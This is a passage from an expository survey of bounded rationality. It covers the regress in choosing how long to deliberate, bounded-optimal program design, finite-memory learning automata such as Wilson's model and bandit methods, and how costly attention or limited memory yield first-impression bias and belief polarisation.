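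1. A rational agent chooses whatever has the highest expected utility once he has paid for his thinking.
2. If thinking is costly, one of the things he has to choose is how long to think.
3. Working out how long to think is also thinking, and it also costs something.
4. So he has to choose how long to spend on working that out, and step 3 applies to this choice too.

An agent who tried to obey step 1 at every level would never begin. In practice he has to make some choice without asking whether it was worth the thought he gave it, and the theory doesn't specify which one.

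In the stopping problem, when each signal costs 0.04, the best rule is worth 0.047 more than reading one signal and guessing. That gain is only slightly more than the cost of one signal. If the effort of drawing up the table outweighs the gain, an agent who faces the problem once would do better to read one signal and guess. But to know whether it does, he needs some idea of how much the best rule would gain him, and finding that out takes most of the calculation.

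Halpern and Pass avoid the regress by assuming that the agent already knows which program is best and needs no computation to find out. They acknowledge that working out the probabilities and utilities that go into the choice also takes computation, and they suggest letting the programs do this too, so that it is counted against the agent. This would count more of the agent's thinking, but still not the choice among these larger programs.

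The economist John Conlisk described the same difficulty in his survey *Why Bounded Rationality?* (1996). To account for optimisation cost, the effort of solving a problem P, an economist can write down a larger problem, F(P), which balances the quality of the solution to P against that effort. But F(P) is usually harder to solve than P, and accounting for the effort of solving F(P) leads to F(F(P)), and so on.

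Barton Lipman proposed a mathematical answer to the regress in *How to Decide How to Decide How to...* (1991). His agent can be uncertain about the best act, the best procedure for finding it, the best way to choose a procedure, and so on. Lipman showed that under suitable conditions a single model can contain all these levels, much as game theorists model beliefs about other people's beliefs. The agent's choice can then be optimal given how he sees his options. This is some reason to think that the idea of a best choice is coherent despite the regress. But the theorist constructs the infinite series of levels, so the result is little help to an agent who wants to know when to stop.

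There is also a more basic reason not to read too much into the regress. An agent reflects by running some program, and the complexity function can include the computation that reflection takes. If the agent has finitely many programs to choose from, one of them has the highest expected utility after that computation is counted. That program may reflect a great deal or not at all. So a best program exists even if nobody can find it, just as a best chess program exists for the eight-megabyte computer.

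How serious the regress is therefore depends on what we use the theory for. Icard, in *Resource Rationality*, distinguishes two uses of the theory, as a standard for assessing how well an agent thinks and as a source of hypotheses about how minds work. A psychologist who wants to predict how long people search their memories can calculate the best strategy herself, and her subjects don't have to, but she still has to explain how they came to have a strategy close to the best one. The regress is a bigger problem for an agent who wants advice, because he has to follow the theory using the same limited computation he needs advice about.

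One can also conclude that such an agent shouldn't optimise at all. *Rational decision-making in resource-bounded agents* argues that a realistic agent's objective cannot be to find optimal plans. That removes step 1 but leaves open how much effort the agent should put into finding a good enough plan.

### When the agent doesn't know the cost

The table also depends on knowing the cost of a signal. Halpern and Pass likewise assume that the players in their games know the cost of every program, but Simon doubted that real organisms have this knowledge.

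Rough knowledge of the cost is sometimes enough. In the stopping problem, a lead of two is best whenever the cost is between 0.028 and 0.059, so the agent only needs to know that the cost is in that range. But an agent who believes the cost is 0.02 when it is really 0.04 will wait for a lead of three and lose 0.036.

He can also treat the cost of a signal as uncertain. Suppose it is either 0.02 or 0.08, with equal chance. If he has to choose a rule without knowing the cost, he does best to use the average, 0.05, and stop at a lead of two, which is worth 0.672. If he could learn the cost first, he would wait for a lead of three when it is 0.02 and stop at a lead of one when it is 0.08, which is worth 0.709 on average. Here he gets the extra 0.037 at no added cost, because he learns the cost when he reads the first signal, and he would read at least one anyway.

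Someone who starts on a proof may not know whether it will take an hour or a year, and he may know little more after the first hour. He can assign a probability to each length of time, but he needs some basis for those probabilities. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* points out a related gap in the theory of logical inductors, which are algorithms that assign probabilities to mathematical claims and improve them over time. The theory gives no effective estimate of how much computation a reasoner will need for a particular task.

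### Who pays for the choice

One reply to the regress, from Russell and Subramanian, is to let the agent's designer choose how the agent deliberates. They argue that accounting for the resources that thinking uses doesn't make much sense for a single decision. In chess with a time limit, the best series of search steps is whichever one ends in the best move, and selecting that series may be harder than finding the move. (This resembles the program that just prints the answer to the primality question.) A designer only needs one program that does well on average over all the positions it will be given, rather than the ideal deliberation for each position.

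They carry this out for a model of a machine that sorts mail. The machine reads the address on each letter and has to send the letter to a bin before the next one arrives, which may happen at any moment. It can run several recognition procedures, of which the slower ones are more accurate. If the designer knew when the next letter would come, he would choose the most accurate procedure that finishes in time. When he doesn't know, it can be better to have the machine run a quick procedure first and then a slower one, so that it has an answer ready if the next letter comes early. The designer chooses the sequence in advance, so the machine never has to decide how long to think. In their experiments, when about six letters arrived per minute, the best sequence did about 7% better than the best single procedure with no extra computing power.

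The designer does have to consider it, and he has limits too. Oesterheld and colleagues object that this approach moves the decision problem from the agent to its designer, and that designing a bounded-optimal agent is generally hard. Russell and Subramanian grant that strict bounded optimality is probably difficult to achieve for a larger range of programs than theirs. Still, moving the problem can help. A designer who spends a month on a machine that sorts millions of letters has spent very little time per letter, and the machine can be good even if building it wasn't the best possible use of his month.

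The designer can also avoid part of the calculation if he has computing power to spare. For the case where he doesn't know the deadline, Russell and Subramanian build a program that runs the best procedure for a deadline of one second, then the best ones for two seconds, four, eight, and so on. On a machine four times as fast, it always has an answer at least as good as that of a program built for the actual deadline. If the deadline is T seconds, the first run of at least T seconds lasts less than 2T on the original machine, and that run and all the earlier ones together take less than 4T, so the faster machine finishes them before the deadline.

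But this works only if the program receives a signal when time is up. If each second of delay instead reduces the answer's value by a certain amount, the program can't determine when to stop. For that case, Russell and Subramanian have the designer set an aspiration level, and the program stops once its answer reaches it. This resembles Simon's satisficing, except that the designer has to know how much value each second of delay takes away to set the level correctly.

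For people and animals, evolution could take the place of the designer. It doesn't calculate anything, so it avoids the regress. Animals that stop searching for food too early or too late simply tend to leave fewer offspring. But selection only favours the better of the strategies that happen to arise, in the conditions that ancestors lived in. It is therefore plausible that people handle some common problems well, such as how long to try to recall a familiar name, but there is much less reason to expect them to stop at the right point when choosing a pension.

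An individual can spread the effort of deciding over his lifetime by forming habits. If the agent in the stopping problem works out the best rule once and uses it a hundred times, he gains 4.7 in total, which may easily outweigh the effort. He could also copy somebody who has already done the work. Conlisk's *Costly Optimizers versus Cheap Imitators* (1980) models a population in which some agents bear a cost to work out the best act and others copy what they have seen. In this model, the imitators can survive because they avoid that cost.

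However, a habit that works well in one situation can work badly in another. The agent who always stops at a lead of two earns 0.707 when signals cost 0.04. If the cost rises to 0.10, the same habit earns 0.500, which he could get by guessing without reading any signals, whereas stopping after one signal would earn 0.600. He therefore has to keep checking whether the situation has changed, and this takes some thought. Lieder and Griffiths suggested in 2017 that people learn from experience to predict which way of thinking suits which kind of problem. On that account, a person needs only a quick judgement about what kind of problem he is facing, but he must have met enough problems of that kind before.

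### Learning instead of calculating

Learning also takes time, and for simple cases we can work out how much. Russell and Subramanian prove that a designer can come close to the best program by learning from examples which procedures to use and how good each one is. If each learned procedure is within 0.01 of the best one with the same running time, and each estimate of quality is within 0.02 of the truth, the resulting program falls short of the best by at most 0.05. If quality is measured on a scale from 0 to 1, a standard statistical bound requires about 6,600 trials to estimate one procedure's quality to within 0.02 with 99% confidence. A mail sorter that handles six letters a minute completes that many trials in less than a day, but few people make any important decision that often. The theorem assumes that the designer already knows the running times and how the deadlines are distributed.

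Oesterheld and colleagues' agents need to know even less. They test rules and follow the ones that deliver the payoffs they predict. The algorithm keeps a budget for each rule. In each round, it caps each rule's predicted payoff at that rule's budget and follows the rule with the highest resulting figure. It then subtracts that figure from the rule's budget and adds the actual payoff. A rule that predicts too much soon uses up its budget and loses its influence. The algorithm also adds small allowances to the budgets. These shrink over time, but their total grows without limit, so a run of bad luck doesn't shut a rule out for good.

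Suppose that such an agent faces the stopping problem repeatedly, that each signal reduces his payoff by 0.04, and that he can stop at a lead of one, two or three. (The theory needs payoffs between 0 and 1, so we have to cap the number of signals and rescale the payoffs.) He doesn't know how accurate the signals are or how much they reduce his payoff. The rule "stop at a lead of two, and expect 0.70" does yield 0.70 on average. He can't go on rejecting it forever, so in the long run he must earn at least that much per round. He gets about the right payoff without ever calculating the value of a signal.

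Payoffs vary so much from round to round that he would have to try each rule about 635 times before the advantage of a lead of two over a lead of one was twice its standard error. Someone who knew the accuracy and the price could get the same answer with a few minutes of arithmetic. Oesterheld and colleagues accept this limitation. Their theory guarantees that agents behave reasonably only in the limit, and it doesn't cover how well they do before then.

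The regress also partly remains because running the learner itself takes computation. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that an agent that has to test every rule that runs within a certain time bound must itself exceed that bound. The excess can grow as slowly as one likes, but it never disappears, so somebody has to decide how large a class of rules is worth testing. They don't think any theory could settle this in general, and in their view a theory of how best to use, say, ten hours of computer time on any given problem "cannot exist".

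## Agents with a fixed number of memory states

An agent with a fixed number of memory states can only try to use them well. The three-state juror in the first section, who moved one state for each witness, gave too much weight to whoever spoke last. There is a better set of rules for the same three states.

### Wilson's model

Andrea Wilson's *Bounded Memory and Biases in Information Processing* (2003) studies an agent who has to find out which of two hypotheses, H or L, is true. They are equally likely at the start, and the truth never changes. In each period, time runs out with a small probability η. If it does, the agent chooses H or L and gets 1 if he is right and 0 if he is wrong. Otherwise he receives another signal, which is right with a fixed probability ρ above one half. If η is 0.001, he can expect about a thousand signals, but he doesn't know which will be the last.

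The signals are free, unlike those in the stopping problem. The agent's only limit is his memory, which has N states. He chooses a state to start in, a rule for moving between states when a signal arrives, and an answer for each state. His rules can be random, so he might move after a certain signal only one time in ten. He can count signals or keep track of time only by using his states.

Wilson's agent chooses all this in advance. An agent who chose his program in advance in the primality bet could regret it once he saw the number. Wilson proves that her agent has no such regrets. In any memory state, he does best to follow the rule he chose, provided he expects to follow it the rest of the time. The proof requires that η stay constant and that the agent not care when he gets his payoff. If there were a known last period, he might learn something from his memory state about how much time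 was left, and might then want to break the rule.

The mathematics goes back to two engineers. In *Learning with Finite Memory*, Hellman and Cover (1970) considered an agent with m states who receives signals forever, and they worked out how low his long-run rate of error can get. Their formula uses likelihood ratios. A signal's likelihood ratio is its probability under one hypothesis divided by its probability under the other. Let γ be the highest likelihood ratio of any signal divided by the lowest, and let π₀ and π₁ be the prior probabilities of the hypotheses. The lowest error rate is

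P* = [2√(π₀π₁γ^(m−1)) − 1] / (γ^(m−1) − 1).

If signals are right 60% of the time, the likelihood ratios are 1.5 and 1/1.5, so γ is 2.25. With even priors, the formula simplifies to 1/(1 + γ^((m−1)/2)), so an agent with three states will be wrong at least 1/3.25 of the time, or about 31%.

The formula applies only if γ^(m−1) is at least as large as the prior odds. If it is smaller, the agent can't do better than to ignore every signal and choose the hypothesis that was more likely at the start. For example, if the prior odds are ten to one, three memory states are too few for the signals to help, because γ^(m−1) is about 5, but five states are enough, because it is about 26.

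Hellman and Cover's agent has to use the same rule at every moment. Cover showed that if the rule can change with time, four states are enough to bring the error rate as close to zero as one likes. But an agent following such a rule needs a clock, which is itself a kind of memory.

### The best automaton

When η is small, the best automaton has a simple form. Wilson shows that its states lie in a line, from state 1, where the agent is most confident of L, to state N, where he is most confident of H. He starts in the middle. In every state between the ends, he moves one step up after a signal for H and one step down after a signal for L. Once he reaches an end, he ignores almost all the signals against his view and only occasionally takes a step back. If time runs out, he answers L in the lower states and H in the upper ones. (In the middle state he can pick either.)

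The original juror already follows most of this design, but he leaves the end states too easily. Suppose his witnesses are right 60% of the time and η is 0.001. By direct calculation, he is right 63% of the time if he steps back whenever a witness contradicts him. If he never steps back, the first witness decides his verdict, so he is right 60% of the time. If he steps back for about one in 25 contrary witnesses, he is right 68% of the time.

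He knows nothing in the middle state, so it makes sense to spend as little time there as possible. He should still leave the ends occasionally, even though he can't tell which end he is at, because signals contradict him more often at the wrong end (60% of the time) than at the right one (40%). If he steps back after a fixed fraction of contrary signals, he will leave the wrong end 1.5 times as often. He is also 1.5 times as likely to step from the middle to the right end as to the wrong one. In the long run he therefore spends 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 times as long at the right end as at the wrong one. If he spends almost no time in the middle, he is right 2.25/3.25 = 69% of the time. An agent who never leaves the ends has only the advantage from the step out of the middle, so he is right 1.5/2.5 = 60% of the time.

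The chance of leaving an end has to be small, so that he is rarely in the middle, but much larger than η, so that he has time to correct himself before he must answer. When η is 0.001, the optimal chance of stepping back after a contrary signal is about 4%. He then stays at the right end for about 60 signals at a time and at the wrong end for about 40. If he expected a hundred times as many signals, the optimal chance would be about 0.4%. It shrinks in proportion to the square root of η. Wilson shows this in the 2014 supplement to her paper.

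This also explains why Hellman and Cover found that there is usually no best rule when the signals go on forever. The agent can always improve a little by leaving the end states less often, but if he stops leaving them, his accuracy drops sharply. Wilson's model has a best rule because the agent has a small chance of having to decide.

### How much memory is worth

As η approaches zero, the probability that Wilson's agent gives the right answer approaches

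1 / (1 + ((1 − ρ)/ρ)^(N−1)).

This is one minus Hellman and Cover's error rate for even priors and signals of this kind. If the agent never leaves the end states, the exponent is only (N − 1)/2. For signals that are right 60% of the time, the results are:

| Memory states | Leaves the ends rarely | Never leaves the ends |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.69 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 0.84 | 0.69 |
| 9 | 0.96 | 0.84 |

Five states that include two permanent end states are therefore no better than three states used properly. In general, N states with permanent ends perform only as well as (N + 1)/2 states used properly. (Wilson's draft gives (N − 1)/2, but her formula implies (N + 1)/2.) The agent in the stopping problem who quit at a lead of two behaves exactly like a five-state automaton with permanent ends. He had a reason to quit because each further signal reduced his payoff. When signals are free, he does better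 with end states he can leave.

Even so, a few states can't match a full memory. The agent with five states is never right more than 84% of the time, however many of these signals it hears. A person who could keep a tally of the signals would reach 84% after only 23 of them and would keep getting closer to certainty after that.

Wilson suggests treating the N states as a store with room for N − 1 signals. In state i, the agent should be exactly as confident as a Bayesian who has heard i − 1 signals for H and N − i for L. When he moves up a state, it is as if he had replaced one of the signals for L with the new signal for H. With five states, he starts with two signals for each. One new signal for H leaves him with three for H and one for L, which gives odds of 2.25 to 1 for H, while a Bayesian who had heard only that signal would give odds of 1.5 to 1.

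The agent also needs a source of randomness, since he has to step back from the end states at random. Randomness can save a great deal of memory. In *On Memory Saved by Randomization*, Hellman and Cover (1971) prove that for any number of states, there are problems in which every deterministic automaton of that size does hardly better than guessing, while a two-state automaton with randomness is almost always right. However, Hellman (1972) shows in *The Effects of Randomization on Finite-Memory Decision Schemes* that for any one problem, some fixed number of extra bits of memory (each bit doubles the number of states) will always make up for the lack of randomness. The extra bits hardly matter if the agent already has a lot of memory.

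### Ignoring weak evidence

Real evidence varies in strength. Wilson allows for this by including any number of different signals, and finds that when η is small enough, the agent should ignore all but the strongest signal for H and the strongest for L.

For example, suppose there are four signals. Their probabilities are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 if H is true, and 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 if L is true. The first signal is four times as likely under H as under L, while the second is only one and a half times as likely. An agent with three states could count both as evidence for H and the other two as evidence for L. These signals would be right 70% of the time, and his accuracy would approach 0.84. If he reacts only to the first and last signals, those are right 80% of the time, and his accuracy approaches 0.94. He ignores half of the signals he receives, but so many are coming that he can wait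 for a strong one instead of using up one of his few steps on a weak one.

This depends on his having plenty of time. If he will almost certainly have to answer tomorrow, he should take account of anything he hears today.

The agent moves only one state after the strongest signal for H, even if that signal is much stronger than the strongest signal for L. He makes up for the imbalance by leaving one end state more readily than the other.

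### When the results change

Wilson published a revised version in *Econometrica* in 2014, under the same title. Wilson (2014) treats the agent as a team, with a new player in charge of each memory state in each period, and finds the best automaton as an equilibrium of the game they play. The main design for small η is unchanged, with the agent reacting only to the strongest signals and moving one state at a time.

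The supplement shows that some of the draft's other results need conditions when priors and signals can be lopsided. States between the ends can also be "sticky", meaning that the agent sometimes ignores even the strongest signal in one direction. An extra memory state is certain to raise his payoff only under a further condition. It can also be best never to leave an end state. In Wilson's example there are two signals and three memory states, and the agent starts out favouring L. He answers L until he gets his first signal for H, then answers H whatever signals follow. The third memory state doesn't raise his payoff. The example requires the signal for H to be much stronger than the signal for L and η not to be too small, so it doesn't contradict the draft's result about long runs of evidence.

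Hu (2022), in *Forgetful updating and stubborn decision-makers*, considers signals of very unequal strength. When a programmer tests whether her program is sound, for example, a failed test nearly proves that it isn't, while a passed test is only weak evidence that it is. Hu shows that for any fixed η, however small, if the strong signal is close enough to conclusive, the best automaton jumps straight to the lowest state when that signal arrives and stays there forever. Wilson keeps the strength of the signals fixed and lets η shrink, so even very rare errors eventually become worth correcting. Hu instead holds η fixed and lets the strong signal approach proof, until errors are too rare to be worth correcting. Which result describes a real agent depends on how much evidence the agent expects compared with how often its strongest evidence is misleading.

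In Hu's setting, as in Wilson's, the agent should completely ignore a third signal that is weak enough, whatever the value of η. But Hu's agent treats two signals of similar strength in the same direction similarly, whereas Wilson's reacts to the stronger and ignores the other.

Hu also proves that no finite automaton can match an ideal Bayesian in Wilson's problem with two signals unless one of the signals is conclusive. For example, if a failed test were conclusive, the programmer would need only enough states to remember whether any test had failed and, if she started out sceptical, to count passes until there were enough to persuade her.

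In all these models, no one controls whether more signals arrive. *Strategic Learning with Asymmetric Rationality* (2025) instead studies an agent with finite memory facing a sender who knows the truth and decides whether to produce another signal. The sender can't fake or hide the result, much like a drug company that has to follow a regulator's rules for trials.

### A world that changes

An investor faces conditions that change, unlike a juror, whose question has a fixed answer. *I'm Doing as Well as I Can* (Halpern, Pass and Seeman, 2012) models an agent who has to act in every round, while conditions switch between good and bad with a small probability π per round. Playing safe always yields a payoff of 0, and taking a risk yields x_G > 0 in good conditions and x_B < 0 in bad ones. The agent never sees his payoffs. He gets a signal about the conditions only when he takes the risk, so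 if he always plays safe, he will never find out that they have improved.

Halpern and colleagues couldn't find the best automaton for this problem. Instead they propose a simple one, which has N + 1 states numbered from 0 to N:

- In state 0 the agent plays safe. After each round there, he moves to state 1 with probability p_exp, to try the risky act again.
- In every other state he takes the risk.
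- After a signal in a chosen set Pos, he moves up one state with probability r_u, unless he is already in state N.
- After a signal in a chosen set Neg, he moves down one state with probability r_d.
- He ignores all other signals.

The top state isn't sticky, unlike the end states in Wilson's automaton. If conditions turn bad, the agent has to notice fairly soon.

Even someone who always knew the conditions could earn only x_G/2 per round on average, because conditions are good half the time. Halpern and colleagues prove that their automaton can get as close to this as one likes. Let the probability of a switch, Π(N), and the probability of exploring, P(N), depend on the number of states. Suppose that as N grows,

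N × Π(N) → 0 and Π(N)/P(N) → 0.

Then, if at least one signal is more likely in one condition than in the other, the automaton's average payoff approaches x_G/2 for a suitable choice of Pos, Neg, r_u and r_d. The first requirement gives the agent time to walk the whole line of states between switches. The second makes it explore often enough to notice soon after conditions improve. P(N) must also go to 0, a third requirement that the theorem as printed leaves out. Otherwise the agent would keep taking the risk in a fixed share of the bad rounds and lose each time.

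This result concerns very large automata in a very stable world. To test small ones, Halpern and colleagues ran simulations with π = 0.001, a gain of 1 in good conditions and a loss of 1 in bad ones. They used the four signals from the example above, with good and bad conditions in place of H and L, and had the agent react only to the first and last. An agent can earn at most 0.5, and one that acts at random earns 0. An automaton with five states earned more than 0.4, and one with two states earned more than 0.15.

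We can check the second figure by hand. With two states, the agent takes the risk until he gets the worst signal, which has probability 0.1 in good conditions and 0.4 in bad ones. After each safe round, he does best to return to the risk with probability 0.2. If we ignore the rounds in which he is still adjusting to a change in conditions, he takes the risk in 0.2/(0.2 + 0.1) = 2/3 of the good rounds and 0.2/(0.2 + 0.4) = 1/3 of the bad ones. His average payoff is ½(2/3) − ½(1/3), or about 0.167.

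Five states let him separate the two conditions much better. If he tries again after 3% of safe rounds, he takes the risk in about 96% of good rounds and 9% of bad ones, once he has settled after a switch. He doesn't need to tune that percentage closely, since Halpern and colleagues found that the best value for five states worked almost as well for larger automata.

### The market-entry experiments

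Halpern and colleagues wanted an automaton that earns a good payoff and also behaves like people. They compared theirs with the results of a contest that Erev, Ert and Roth (2010) announced in *A Choice Prediction Competition for Market Entry Games*. In the contest's experiments, people chose repeatedly between a safe act with a constant payoff and a risky one whose payoff depended on other players' choices, which they couldn't observe. The organisers invited researchers to submit computer models to predict people's choices, and ranked the models by prediction error.

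Before the contest, the organisers tested several models of their own. According to *2nd Choice Prediction Competition*, the contest's announcement, the best was I-SAW. An I-SAW player sometimes explores by switching to the other act, but usually repeats his last one. If the latest result is surprising enough to make him reconsider, he picks whichever act did better in a small sample of past rounds. The winning entry, by Wei Chen and colleagues, added a memory limit to I-SAW, which made its players rely even more on a few past observations.

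Halpern and colleagues point out that their automaton does all of these things. It explores when it leaves state 0. It repeats its previous action after an uninformative signal, and sometimes after an informative one. Its current state works like a small sample of recent signals, since each step up stands for one more good signal.

The automaton only partly resembles I-SAW, because an I-SAW player may explore by choosing either option, whereas the automaton never plays safe in order to explore. Halpern and colleagues also claim only a qualitative match with what people do. Such a match is weaker evidence than a low prediction error, because many different models can produce repeated choices, occasional exploration and neglect of the distant past.

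### Slot machines

An agent with more than two options has to decide which of them to learn about. The usual model is the multi-armed bandit, a row of slot machines that pay out with different unknown probabilities. In *The Two-Armed-Bandit Problem With Time-Invariant Finite Memory*, Cover and Hellman (1970) solved a version with two machines and a player with limited memory. The player knows both probabilities but not which machine has which.

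Liu and Halpern (2020), in *Bounded Rationality in Las Vegas*, let the number of machines be anything and the odds be unknown. Each play pays 1 or 0. They call a method optimal if its average payoff approaches that of the best machine, and they prove that no finite automaton is optimal in general. Either the automaton can reach a state from which it plays the same machine forever, or it can't. If it can, there is some chance that a run of luck will lock it onto the wrong machine, at least when the machines stand in a certain order. If it can't, then it keeps playing inferior machines at some minimum rate, because it has only finitely many states and none of them rules this out. Wilson's agent faces the same choice at his end states. More states can make the loss as small as one likes, but never zero. (There are a few exceptions. If some machine always pays, the player can simply leave each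 machine the first time it fails.)

Liu and Halpern then propose a method similar to Simon's satisficing. The player sets a high aspiration level, such as a success rate of 79.5%, and tries one machine at a time. He uses a counter to compare each machine with an imaginary one that meets the aspiration exactly. A success moves the counter up with probability 0.205, the chance that the imaginary machine would have failed, and a failure moves it down with probability 0.795. If the counter reaches 20, the player stays with the machine for good. If it falls to −3, he moves on to the next one. If he rejects every machine, he lowers his aspiration by one percentage point and starts again, much as Simon's house seller lowers his price.

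In a simulation with 50 machines and 100 aspiration levels, the player needed 115,000 states, and 17 bits are enough to record which one it is in. After 50,000 plays, the success rate of the chosen machine was on average 0.008 below that of the best one. The gap was 0.003 for Thompson sampling, which plays each machine with the probability that it is the best given the results so far. It was 0.025 for another common method, which usually plays the machine with the best record and occasionally a random one. Both methods need unlimited memory because they keep a full record for every machine.

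Liu and Halpern see several human traits in their aspiration method. A player using it starts out optimistic, gives up on a machine after a few failures, needs much more evidence to settle on one, and may then stay with a "lucky" machine forever. But limited memory alone doesn't make a player behave like this. Liu and Halpern also tested an elimination tournament, in which the player alternates between two machines until one is well ahead, then replaces the loser with a new machine. This method treats the two machines alike, used slightly fewer states and came within 0.007 of the best machine. They prefer the aspiration method because a real gambler wouldn't keep walking back and forth across the casino, which has to do with the effort of moving rather than limited memory.

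## How early evidence and prior leanings come to dominate

Suppose a juror hears two witnesses for guilt and then two equally reliable witnesses for innocence. By Bayes' rule, he should end with the belief he started with. But if attending to testimony takes effort, or if his memory is limited, he can end up fairly sure of guilt, or of innocence if the witnesses speak in the reverse order. Costly attention and limited memory produce this effect in different ways.

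### Evidence the agent doesn't read

In the stopping problem, when signals are right 70% of the time and reading each one lowers the payoff by 0.04, the agent does best to stop once one value leads by two. If the signals are 1, 1, 0, 0, he reads the first two, becomes 84.5% sure that the bit is 1, and stops. If they are 0, 0, 1, 1, he stops after two signals, 84.5% sure that the bit is 0. Someone who read all four would give each value a 50% probability in both cases.

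The influence of later signals falls quickly. If we group the signals in pairs, as before, he always reads the first pair. Each pair he reads cancels out 42% of the time, and he reads the next pair only when that happens. He therefore reads the third and fourth signals 42% of the time, the fifth and sixth 18% of the time, and the ninth and tenth only 3% of the time. The tenth signal is exactly as informative as the first, but he rarely reads far enough for it to change his mind.

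Halpern and Pass offer this as a simple explanation of first-impressions bias. They contrast it with Wilson's analysis of finite memory, which they find elegant but very complex and valid only in the limit. They argue that after a fixed number of signals the agent's estimate is so good that another signal isn't worth the effort of processing. This is right for an agent who chooses the number in advance, but not for one who decides after each signal whether to continue. When the signals so far are evenly split, that agent knows as little as he did at the start and has the same reason to read on, so he ignores later evidence only if the earlier evidence mostly pointed one way.

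The result also holds when evidence arrives continuously rather than one signal at a time. *Selective Memory Equilibrium* describes an old version of the problem, named after the statistician Abraham Wald, in which the agent gives up some payoff for as long as he watches the evidence. He also stops once he is sufficiently certain.

This agent doesn't misread any signals. The order of the signals he has read doesn't affect his belief, and the last one always supports his verdict, since it completes the lead. When he is 84.5% sure, he is right 84.5% of the time. He looks biased only to an observer who also counts the signals he skipped. She would call him overconfident if the signals were 1, 1, 0, 0, and underconfident if they were five 1s, which would make someone who read them all 98.6% sure.

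Vaccari (2024), in *Belief patterns with information processing*, makes a similar point with a different kind of cost. His agents can process information superficially without effort, or make an effort to process it precisely. An observer who overlooks this effort may think the agents favour evidence for what they already believe, react too little to new information, or resist evidence against their views. Yet they all follow Bayes' rule and make the best use of their effort.

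### Two readers with different leanings

If two ideal Bayesians agree on how reliable the signals are, they can't polarise. Each signal multiplies both their odds by the same factor, so it moves them in the same direction.

Now take two agents who pay for what they read. Agent A has already seen one signal for 0 and agent B has seen one for 1, so A thinks the bit is 1 with probability 30% and B with probability 70%. Both can then read the same three signals, 0, 1, 1, at 0.04 each:

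1. Both read the 0. It gives A a lead of two for 0, so he stops, 84.5% sure of 0. B is now at a tie.
2. B reads the first 1, which puts him back at 70% for 1.
3. B reads the second 1 and stops, 84.5% sure of 1.

If A had read all three, he would have been at 50%. Instead, he and B have moved further apart, although the same evidence was available to both.

Halpern and Pass describe this pattern in words. The figures here, including the following calculation of how common it is, come from direct arithmetic and are not theirs. The first shared signal always stops one of the two agents: a 0 stops A and a 1 stops B. The other agent is then at a tie and reads on until he has a lead of two, which will be on the correct side 84.5% of the time. The two end up opposed if his verdict goes against the first shared signal. If the bit is 1, the chance of this is

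0.3 × 0.845 + 0.7 × 0.155 = 0.36,

and by symmetry it is the same if the bit is 0. So about 36% of the time they finish with opposite beliefs, each held more strongly than before. The rest of the time they agree.

Their leanings also affect how often they are right. Suppose the bit is 1. A can reach the right answer only if the first shared signal is a 1, because a 0 would make him stop. After a 1 he has an 84.5% chance of being right, so he is right 0.7 × 0.845 = 59% of the time. B stops at the right answer if the first shared signal is a 1 and has an 84.5% chance of reaching it otherwise, so he is right 95% of the time. A does worse because of bad luck, not foolishness, since he is among the 30% of such agents who start with a misleading signal. Averaged over both kinds of start, the agent is right 0.3 × 0.591 + 0.7 × 0.953 = 84.5% of the time, as the stopping rule implies.

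Lasting disagreement is less likely when signals cost less. At a cost of 0.02 per signal, both agents wait for a lead of three, and the chance that they end up opposed falls to about 15%. At a cost of 0.08, a lead of one is enough, so neither agent reads anything. They still disagree, but they don't move further apart. Evidence can therefore polarise these agents only if the cost per signal is low enough that they read some of it but high enough that they don't read it all.

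This explanation assumes that the agents know how reliable the signals are and how much utility they lose by reading one. It also assumes, as does the rest of Halpern and Pass's theory, that they lose no utility by finding the best rule. Finally, it assumes that they can leave evidence unread and don't tell each other what they have seen. If A and B shared their earlier signals, those signals would cancel out, and both agents would start at 50%, stop at the same moment, and agree.

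### Evidence the agent can't store

Wilson's agents receive every signal without effort, so they have no reason to stop reading. But her best automaton rarely leaves the first or last of its states, which are arranged in a line, and this is enough to make two agents polarise.

Her simplest example has four memory states, from state 1 (most confident of L) to state 4 (most confident of H). One agent starts in state 2 and the other in state 3, and both receive a low signal followed by two high ones. The low signal moves the first agent to state 1, where he will probably ignore both high signals. The second agent moves down to state 2, then up to 3 and then 4, so both end up more convinced of what they were already inclined to believe.

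This is the same evidence A and B had, with H in place of 1. We can also make the starting beliefs the same. If signals are right 70% of the time and the agents expect a long run of them, the four states correspond to probabilities of about 7%, 30%, 70% and 93% for H. The table shows how each agent's probability for H (or for 1) changes.

| Agent | Start | After the low signal | After one high signal | After two high signals |
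|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads and remembers everything, leans to L | 30% | 16% | 30% | 50% |
| Pays for signals, leans to L | 30% | 16% | 16% | 16% |
| Has four states, leans to L | 30% | 7% | 7% | 7% |
| Reads and remembers everything, leans to H | 70% | 50% | 70% | 84% |
| Pays for signals, leans to H | 70% | 50% | 70% | 84% |
| Has four states, leans to H | 70% | 30% | 70% | 93% |

The third row shows the most likely course. If the agent steps back from state 1 after one contrary signal in 25, there is a 92% chance that he will still be there after both high signals. (Halpern and colleagues retell the example with five states but attribute each agent's final verdict to the other.)

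The agents may have no evidence for their initial leanings. With four states, none is neutral, so an agent who thinks H and L equally likely must still start in state 2 or state 3, which are equally good by symmetry. Two agents with identical beliefs could start in different states and then diverge.

Wilson also shows that balanced evidence can polarise. She models a well-known experiment on attitudes to capital punishment with two agents who have five states each. One starts in state 2 and the other in state 4, and they read two reports for each side in the same random order. The gap between them widens in all six possible orders. In two of these (low, high, high, low and high, low, low, high), the first agent finishes in state 1 and the second in state 5. In the other four, one agent reaches his end state and the other finishes where he started, having correctly concluded that the evidence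 was balanced.

More generally, she proves that any two agents who start in different states, neither at an end, have some chance of moving apart in this way if they receive enough signals. The chance rises when either starts nearer to his own end. It is very small for agents who start without strong leanings and have very many states, because they reach the wrong end only after a very long run of misleading signals.

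In the published 2014 version of her paper, Wilson still explains confirmation bias and belief polarisation, among other patterns. She assumes that the agent expects a long run of signals and can't treat the first few differently from later ones. He therefore uses the rule that works best over the whole run, even though it performs badly at the start.

*Updating Beliefs when Evidence is Open to Interpretation* (Fryer, Harms and Jackson, 2015) describes another way for memory to polarise people. Some of the signals in its model are ambiguous. The agent uses Bayes' rule to interpret each one, then forms his beliefs from the interpretations. Suppose A and B both get a report that fits 0 and 1 equally well. A leans towards 0, so he records it as a signal for 0, and his probability of 1 falls from 30% to 15.5%. B leans towards 1, so he records it as a signal for 1, and his probability of 1 rises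 from 70% to 84.5%. Both are now surer, although the report contained no information. Fryer and colleagues show that this way of updating is best for an agent with limited memory who cares little enough about the future.

### How first impressions fade

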